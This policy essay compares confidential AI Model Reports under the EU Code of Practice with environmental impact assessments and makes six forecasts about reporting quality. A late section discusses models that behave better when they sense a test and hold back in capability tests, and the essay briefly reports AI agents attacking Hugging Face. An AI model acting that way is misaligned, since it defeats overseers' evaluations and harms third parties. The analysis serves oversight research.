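Kågström found in 2016 that EIA consultants learn what standard an authority will accept and can seldom get clients to pay for more. Selbst cites a similar complaint about social impact assessments, that regulators have few resources for checking quality and companies write documents that barely pass.

AI developers can learn the same lesson quickly because they repeatedly send reports to the AI Office. If the office questions a chapter on cyber-attacks but accepts a thin one on manipulation, the next report will have a better chapter on cyber-attacks. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggested that large companies already settle for the middle of its ranking.

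The main protection is that one office, the AI Office, reads every model report. If one developer justifies its safety margin in ten pages and another does so in two lines, the same official can compare them. Under EIA, a county planning officer might see one quarry report in five years. The AI Office still needs enough specialists to notice when a ten-page justification is wrong.

Developers will most likely describe their models and tests well but give weak arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable (80% confidence). Lee and colleagues reported in 1999 that EIA reports had a similar imbalance. Model Reports are confidential, so a test of this prediction would have to use published system cards. Two people could separately grade 20 cards from A to F, as the Manchester method requires. The prediction would be wrong if the arguments about risk passed as often as the descriptions.

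### Many small changes and few refusals

Most projects in the 2003 Danish evaluation changed only slightly, and refusals were uncommon in the Dutch commission's 1996 international survey. A company with a finished design will accept a noise screen because it is cheap, but resist moving the pit. The authority has no duty to refuse the project and may want the jobs it would bring.

An AI developer that has paid for a training run is in much the same position. It can add a filter, reserve the riskiest functions for vetted customers or wait a few weeks. When OpenAI and Anthropic changed their releases in 2026, they usually made changes like these.

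There are two reasons to expect more refusals than in EIA. The Code obliges a developer to hold back a model that exceeds its own risk limit. Withholding a model is also cheaper than abandoning a quarry, because the developer can retrain the model and may have others to sell in the meantime, as OpenAI had when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

Even so, developers will probably withhold few models. Of the next 20 major models that signatories of the Code release or publicly plan to release, safety concerns will keep at most three off the market for six months or longer (80% confidence). Four or more would refute this prediction. That would happen only about 13% of the time if developers withheld one model in ten on average, and about 59% of the time if they withheld one in five. The count would miss any model that a company dropped without telling anyone.

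### An author with a stake in the result

Facebook's 2018 assessment of its role in violence in Myanmar shows how wording can obscure harm. After more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, Facebook hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, which interviewed about 60 people and published its findings. Researchers at Data & Society note that the consultants never used the word "refugee" or a synonym, and wrote about "rights holders" instead. That term is normal in human rights work, so the consultants may not have been protecting their client, but it doesn't convey that these people had fled their country.

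Payment can affect findings as well as wording. Duflo and colleagues showed in 2013 that the same Indian auditors reported differently when someone other than the factory chose and paid them. An AI developer writes its own report, so it has at least as much influence over the result as a project developer that hires EIA consultants.

The Code requires external evaluators, but the developer chooses them. Selbst expected private assessors to depend on the industry's money and on a reputation for being friendly to it. Researchers at Data & Society suggest alternative or pooled funding, which would resemble the common fund in the Indian experiment. The Code's better safeguard lets the AI Office ask for more samples of a model's answers, and the AI Act lets the Office run its own tests.

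These checks make invented results unlikely, but they do much less to control the choice of tests, the wording of findings or the width of a safety margin. Another Data & Society text, quoted in the reading list *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, argues that the main risk of self-regulation comes from industry's power to define methods and measures, more than from corrupted reports.

If the developer's choices are biased, outside testers should tend to get more worrying results. When a developer and an outside body test the same model for the same risk and disagree, the outside result will usually be more worrying (70% confidence). The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 findings on GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. Outsiders may publish alarming results more readily than reassuring ones, so a fair test should include only cases where they promised in advance to publish. The prediction would be wrong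 if the developer's result was more worrying in at least five of the first ten such disagreements.

### Forecasts that nobody checks

In their 2000 audit, Wood, Dipper and Jones could not check many of the predictions, and quarry companies have little reason to collect the missing data.

AI developers have more reason than developers of EIA projects to check their predictions. OpenAI and Anthropic release several models a year, so a company that learns why it misjudged one model can apply that to the next, whereas a quarry company may not need another groundwater forecast for 15 years. Models also leave records that help with checking. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, investigators could read the messages the agents had exchanged.

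The Code's rules on updates, incident reports and safety margins also help. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) supports updating and treats American environmental statements as a model, but warns that piecemeal documentation made it hard to see the whole. The same could happen with Model Reports if each update covers only the latest change, because AI Office staff would have to read a year's updates together to notice that a model's risk had gradually risen.

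AI forecasts will therefore probably get more checking than EIA forecasts, but mostly after something has gone wrong. There is a 70% chance that no signatory will publish a count of how many risk judgements in its earlier reports turned out right or wrong. The chance is not higher because a developer with a good record might want to publicise it. One published count covering at least a year of reports would refute this prediction.

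### Late, split and padded assessments

A Model Report reaches the AI Office at release or later, which is too late to influence the model's design. The Code does require developers to assess risks during development, but any changes they make then will be as hard for outsiders to see as the changes Danish applicants made before applying.

AI developers have less reason to pad their reports. GHK and Technopolis found in 2008 that Polish authorities asked for everything because they feared appeals. People outside the AI Office aren't allowed to read Model Reports, so they can't appeal against them. A company's lawyers might still include every test they can find, in case the Office later asks why one was missing.

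Splitting is the most likely of the three problems, because a developer could use the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models to move to a much more capable model in small steps without external tests.

Exemptions can also do some good. Selbst describes Bradley Karkkainen's argument about American EIA, where a company can submit a short assessment instead of a full statement if it adopts practices that authorities have accepted before. Full statements are expensive, so companies have a reason to adopt those practices. Similarly, an AI developer might keep a new model close to one it has fully tested so that it can skip another round of outside tests.

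Marketing also discourages splitting, because a company that advertises a major advance will find it awkward to tell the AI Office that the model's abilities have hardly changed. It could still use the exemption for smaller updates that it does not advertise.

I predict that at least one signatory will use the exemption for a series of releases that ends with a model clearly more capable than the original reference model. My confidence is only 55%, because the AI Office may close this loophole first. The Office could settle the question by publishing the reference model for every exempted release. The prediction would be wrong if no such series appeared.

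### No independent reader for each report

In most of the EU, the competent authority judges an EIA report alone, even if it wants the project to go ahead. In the Netherlands, a commission also reviews reports, and Onneweer's 2022 study showed how often it found essential gaps that authorities had missed or accepted.

The AI Office resembles the Dutch commission in some ways. It doesn't sell models, and it will read many reports of the same kind, so its staff can become experienced at judging them. But it is part of an institution that wants Europe to have a successful AI industry. Unlike the Dutch commission's advice, the AI Office's opinion of a Model Report stays private.

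External evaluators do not fill this gap, because they test the model and do not have to review the report. An evaluator might measure a model's hacking ability correctly and never see the developer's argument that the result is acceptable. The embedded evaluators now under discussion could fill the gap if developers let them read that argument and they were free to publish their opinion of it.

No body outside the AI Office is likely to review every Model Report from three or more developers and publish its verdicts. Confidence in this prediction is 85%, the highest of the six, because such a body would need to obtain money, expert staff and access to confidential reports within two years.

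### How much the helpful differences help

The most useful difference is that the AI Office can rerun a developer's tests on the same model the following week, while most EIA forecasts cannot be checked until after construction.

Such checks are more likely to catch flaws when developers report repeatedly. Suppose a developer's report contains 20 tests, two of them badly flawed, and the AI Office reruns four at random. The chance that it picks at least one flawed test is about 37%. If the developer sends four such reports a year, that chance rises to about 84% over the year. A quarry company that applied once a decade would face only one such check in that time, so its flaws would probably go undetected. With only about ten developers to supervise, the AI Office could also soon learn whose tests were reliable and spend more time on the others.

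Having few developers and one recipient also creates a risk that officials will adopt the industry's view, because they will deal with the same company staff for years and some may hope to work for the companies later. Selbst warns that this risk is greater when outsiders cannot see the dealings between regulators and industry. If each country had its own office, some might object when another became too lenient, although each would have fewer experts.

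Setting risk limits in advance makes it harder for an AI developer to see a bad result and then decide that it is acceptable. EIA writers can do this easily, since Singh and colleagues found in 2020 that most reports did not clearly explain how they had judged significance. But AI developers can revise their limits, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge in February 2026, so setting them in advance is less useful than it sounds. Limits would be more useful if the AI Office published the date of every change, so that outsiders could see whether a company had raised one shortly before a model reached it.

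Updates and incident reports give the AI Office information that an environmental authority rarely receives. But they depend on the developer noticing a problem, and OpenAI missed several warnings before the July 2026 attack. They also arrive after release, so they are more useful for judging a developer's next model than for preventing harm from the current one.

### How much the harmful differences hurt

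The lack of a consent decision matters more for bargaining than for refusals, which are rare in EIA anyway. The British planning officers in Wood and Jones's 1997 study could set terms before work began, whereas any change the AI Office demands after reading a Model Report will probably affect customers who already rely on the model. When the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, every user lost access.

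A weak report also has milder consequences for an AI developer than for a quarry company. The authority can delay a quarry until the company supplies the information missing from its EIA report. The AI Office can ask questions about an incomplete Model Report and perhaps impose a fine, but the developer can sell the model in the meantime.

Members of the public most often find the mistakes in EIA reports, but they can't comment on a Model Report that is confidential. American agencies, by contrast, must respond formally to every public comment on an environmental statement, according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*.

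Selbst gives the best defence of confidentiality, which is that companies will write vaguely in published assessments to protect themselves from rivals and critics, but may be franker in private ones. He suggests that regulators could publish the general lessons. This would suit the AI Office, which could explain, without naming companies, which arguments for accepting a risk it had found weak. But as long as the Office says little in public, outsiders cannot tell whether confidentiality has made the reports franker.

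It is less clear that someone other than the developer should write an AI model report. Company staff are less independent, but they can influence the model earlier, for example by warning colleagues about problems during training. The best arrangement is probably for company staff to do the early assessment and for someone else to check the conclusions.

The most difficult problem is that a model may pick up signs that a task is artificial and behave better than it would for a customer, whereas a river flows the same whether or not anyone measures it. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a safety test, and those runs are a fair sample of normal use, its failure rate is very probably below about 1%. If the model behaves differently in tests, the 300 runs are weak evidence about normal use.

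Rerunning the test would not help, because the AI Office would get the same reassuring result. So repeatable tests are much better evidence of what a model can do than of how it will behave. Even tests of ability can mislead if a model refuses or holds back, though a developer can make a cautious assumption about refusals, as OpenAI did with Astra. The checkers in the Indian experiment solved a similar problem by visiting factories unannounced. The nearest equivalent for AI is to examine records of real use, but the developer controls those records, and they may contain customers' private information.

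### Limits of the comparison

Comparing AI model reports with EIA can reveal only weaknesses that EIA has had. A quarry cannot flood a village before it is dug, but an AI model can cause harm before it is released. An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack. None of the six predictions covers models that companies use only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

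People who live beside a quarry know where the dust comes from, but researchers at Data & Society note that the effects of algorithms are spread widely and hard to trace to one cause, so complaints are less likely to expose a bad forecast. The researchers also stress that a system can do harm while working as intended. An accurate face-recognition system, for example, can frighten people away from a protest. EIA covers the noise of a quarry that is working normally, but the Code concentrates on four severe risks, so even accurate predictions about Model Reports would reveal little about the everyday harms of AI.

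Early Model Reports may also be a poor guide to later ones. Barker and Wood showed in 1999 that EIA reports improved during the 1990s, so poor early Model Reports may only show that developers are new to the task. AI developers write reports more often than quarry companies do, so their reports may improve faster. But AI models also change faster than quarries do, so tests that worked well in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028.

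About ten companies will supply most of the evidence, so a change of policy at one of them could make a prediction fail even if its reasoning was sound. The predictions also depend on one another, because a much larger AI Office could improve the reports, check more results and make splitting harder. If they were independent, there would be only about a 15% chance that all six come true. At the stated confidence levels, one or two will probably fail.

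| Weakness in EIA | Prediction for AI up to the end of 2028 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities accept reports that are only good enough | Developers describe models and tests better than they justify the remaining risk | 80% | In 20 graded system cards, the reasoning passes as often as the description |
| Many small changes, few refusals | At most three of the next 20 major models stay off the market for six months or more over safety | 80% | Four or more do |
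| The author has a stake in the result | When developers and outside testers disagree, the outside result is usually more worrying | 70% | The developer's result is more worrying in at least five of the first ten disagreements |
| Nobody checks the forecasts | No signatory publishes a count of its right and wrong risk judgements | 70% | One publishes a count covering at least a year of reports |
| Late, split or padded assessment | At least one signatory uses a series of exemptions to reach a clearly more capable model | 55% | The AI Office publishes every reference model, and no such series appears |
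| No independent review of each report | No outside body reviews every report from three or more developers and publishes its verdicts | 85% | Such a body starts work |
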